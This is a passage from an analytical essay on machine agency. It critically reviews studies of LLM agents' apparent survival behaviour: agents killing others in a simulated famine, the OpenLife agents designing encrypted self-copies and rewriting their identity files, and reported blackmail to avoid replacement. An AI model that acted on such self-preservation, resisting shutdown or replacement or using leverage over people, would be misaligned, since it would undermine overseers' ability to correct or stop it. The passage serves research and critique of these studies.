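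A single module can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, three modules joined to form a triangle and three others formed a star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the resulting flat shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh module and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66 per cent faster on a 10-degree slope. In another experiment, a robot dropped a "dead" module and picked up a replacement.

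The robots take in finished modules made by people, so they don't metabolize in the biologists' sense. Still, they go further towards individuality than Elmer and Elsie, which recharged themselves but never changed a part.

They do much worse on the other two conditions, because in every physical experiment a human operator controlled the modules from a keyboard and decided that the robot should grow and how. Even with an operator, folding the flat shape into a tetrahedron was hard to learn. Wyder and colleagues adjusted the slope and the obstacle over 37 attempts, and after the last adjustment the operator succeeded on the sixth try. They also ran 2,000 simulations in which the modules moved at random for twenty minutes. The flat shape formed in 44.3 per cent of the runs but never folded into a tetrahedron.

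No machine described so far meets all three conditions, but different machines meet different ones, and it is hard to see what would prevent engineers from combining them. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) agrees with Heylighen that present systems pursue only the goals that people assign them. But he argues that a machine able to seek energy and reproduce itself could acquire agency of its own without being clever, as bacteria did. He therefore recommends engineering standards to stop machines from collecting energy directly from their environment. This rule would be very broad, since it would cover even harmless devices such as solar-powered garden lamps. Hossaini's reasoning nevertheless shows that the self-maintenance account need not rule out machine agency and can be used to specify what a machine would need to have it.

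### A famine in a simulation

Language-model agents sometimes act as though they wanted to survive, even though nobody has built them to need anything. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied this on a simulated 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 by finding food, and died if it ran out. Agents could also share energy, kill others for theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive.

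In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent could last about 20 steps by staying still, or roughly twice that by killing its neighbour. In a separate test, the experimenters told each agent to fetch treasure from the north. The route was safe for some agents, but for others it crossed a poison zone, with a warning that anyone who stepped there would soon die. The table gives percentages of trials.

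| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure, safe route | Went for the treasure, through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
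| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models showed some survival-oriented behaviour, but the table supports a weaker claim. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of the ordinary trials. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared, and it walked into the poison every time. If there is a survival instinct here, it is present in some models and absent in others, unlike hunger in mice.

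The number of trials also seems to have been small. The article doesn't state it, but all the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials for each. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six after being told that it was playing a game. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the extra sentence had no effect.

Even if the effect is real, it fits two explanations and doesn't show which is correct. Masumori and Ikegami take it as a hint that GPT-4o's aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, because the aggression faded when the situation became a game. This is a reasonable interpretation, since someone who cared about dying would care less about dying in a game. But a system that continues each story in the style of its opening would also become less aggressive, because stories about starving people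 contain more killings than descriptions of friendly games do.

The poison test has a similar weakness. An agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure has no reason to set out, even if the treasure is all it cares about. In a better test, the agent would know that it would live just long enough to deliver the treasure. If it still refused, it would be valuing something more than the task.

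The instructions set no goal of survival, but they mentioned it repeatedly. They included the phrase "you die" and the option to "attack and kill", and they listed each agent's parent, descendants and number of steps survived. The agent was also asked to describe its "thoughts and feelings". Milder wording than "attack and kill" gave similar results, but the milder versions still described a world of death and descendants. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to the training text, because people who write about food, danger and rivals bring in habits of thought that evolution gave them. If this plausible explanation is right, the agents inherited the behaviour from human authors, and the explanation does not refer to the agents' own needs.

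In a world with plenty of food, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being instructed to. The variance of their energy at reproduction rose with the mean, roughly as 1.06 × mean^1.8. This kind of relation, which ecologists call Taylor's law, is poor evidence of anything lifelike, because it appears in data on share trading and internet traffic as well as in counts of animals and plants.

### Six agents on a budget

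Masumori, Ikegami and others then moved from a simulated world to the internet. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks, ending in mid-June. Two used Anthropic's Claude, two used Google's Gemini, one used a GPT model, and one used a smaller model on a local computer. Each agent had a memory of linked statements and a few text files describing who it was and how to act. Software started the agent at intervals and gave it these files to read, and the agent could rewrite them for its next run.

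The agents also had a budget that shrank with each use of the language model, and the researchers counted an empty budget as death. They gave the agents no other task. The agents could publish, trade and write to people, and in principle they could earn enough to continue.

No agent earned enough to keep going before the initial balance of 600 dollars ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of 15 dollars a day. Around the 79th day, an agent called sami compiled its essays into a book and offered it for sale. Six days later a stranger bought a copy for 5 dollars, a third of a day's basic income.

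The agents failed partly because websites require telephone numbers and proof that the visitor is human, which makes it hard for software to open an account or receive money. But Masumori and colleagues also observed that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much worse at finding the problems it would have to solve to keep running. A bacterium, by contrast, finds food without being given the task, although it can't do things like write an essay.

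One episode came closer to what a cell does. The software at first woke sami every five minutes, at a few cents each time. At 4 cents, that would be $11.52 a day. Much of the money went on waking up only to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. An agent that wakes less often when money is short is protecting its budget, much as a cell might burn less when its energy store is low. After this budget crisis, sami also rewrote the file that described it, with a greeting "To the next self who wakes up".

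Such behaviour is hard to interpret, mainly because the agents' instructions changed during the project. The software on which OpenLife runs originally included a statement that each agent had no independent goals and an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed both, described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world", and replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" in the records with "Self" and "Other". Spontaneous activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what emerged by itself from the effect of the new description. "Spontaneous" is also a broad label, covering any message that an agent sent when nobody had written in the previous fifteen minutes, including messages that followed a scheduled awakening.

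People also helped a good deal by creating accounts, repairing failures and adding features, often at an agent's request. Needing help doesn't by itself count against the agents, since a baby needs help too. But a baby's body mostly keeps itself alive, whereas people maintained nearly everything here.

The third problem is that the models' training text contains many stories about machines that want to live, and sami's greeting would suit a character in one. The agents could also find out that they were part of an artificial life experiment, and the subject came up in their conversations.

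Researchers could run a controlled comparison by giving two groups of agents the same instructions and the same warning about an empty budget, but quietly refilling the budgets of one group. If both groups saved money equally, the warning would explain the saving. If only the agents with shrinking budgets changed their behaviour, they would at least be responding to their actual budgets.

The agents' writing grew more distinct over the weeks when they worked alone, but not when they talked to one another. Masumori and colleagues call this individuation, but it isn't individuality in Barandiaran's sense. Two diaries also grow more different as their owners lead different lives, yet neither diary produces itself. The agents' files come closer to Barandiaran's sense, because each awakening rewrites the text that shapes the next. But an agent doesn't decay when its budget runs out, since its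 files remain on the disk and it can resume when somebody pays. The agents also designed a way to move an encrypted copy of an agent to another computer if its own failed. Masumori and colleagues don't claim that OpenLife is alive or that it produces itself.

The budget is still a real constraint, because computing costs money and OpenLife would stop without it, whereas a norn starves only because its program makes it starve. OpenLife's agents therefore depend on a real supply that their own actions could affect, but they have no body or structure that this supply keeps from falling apart.

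### Three kinds of self-preservation

An agent that copies itself to another computer to avoid being switched off may be doing so as a means to finishing a task. If it has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a report when left running and no chance when switched off, the report alone gives it a reason to keep running. But if a newer system will take over and has a 95 per cent chance of finishing, the same goal gives the agent a reason to accept being switched off. Experimenters can therefore test for this kind of self-preservation by offering a better replacement or by cancelling the task.

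Heylighen doubts that such reasoning makes AI dangerous. He argues that no system could work out which actions best serve a goal in the real world, because there are too many possibilities. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. But a chess program can protect its queen without examining them all. Similarly, an agent needs only one step of reasoning to conclude that it can't finish a report if someone switches it off.

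The agent may instead be imitating fictional characters. Models have learned from many stories in which a threatened character fights back, and a prompt that resembles the opening of such a story may lead a model to continue it. To test for imitation, experimenters can change the wording without changing the agent's real situation, or train a model on text from which talk of survival has been removed. If the behaviour changes or disappears, the agent was imitating. Imitation can still do harm, for example if the agent deletes real files.

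These explanations can both be true of one agent, since a model might learn from stories that it can't finish a job if it is dead. Masumori and colleagues cite experiments by Anthropic in which models used blackmail to avoid being replaced, and they suggest that the impulse to survive may already be present and emerge in a suitable setting. The blackmail shows that some models act to avoid being stopped, contrary to Heylighen's description of a passive machine, but not that they had anything to preserve beyond the task or the role.

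In an organism, self-preservation constitutes the system, because a cell exists only as long as its activity keeps rebuilding it. Testing whether this is true of another system requires stopping its activity and seeing what is left, since its behaviour under threat doesn't show it. A cell that stops falls apart, but when a language-model agent stops, its weights and notes stay as they were, like the wires of the electricity grid's control centre in a blackout. This test is enough to distinguish the agent from a cell, though Jaeger would add that the agent doesn't make the machinery that runs it, and Kiefer that the machinery's operation doesn't depend on its own fluctuations.

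Constitutive self-preservation doesn't require a wish to survive, as the lettuce and the hunger strikers show. Engineers might therefore build a robot that produced all its own parts but didn't resist being switched off. Whether that robot had purposes would depend on what one thinks self-production contributes to having them. The struggles of OpenLife's agents to earn a few dollars wouldn't help answer that question.
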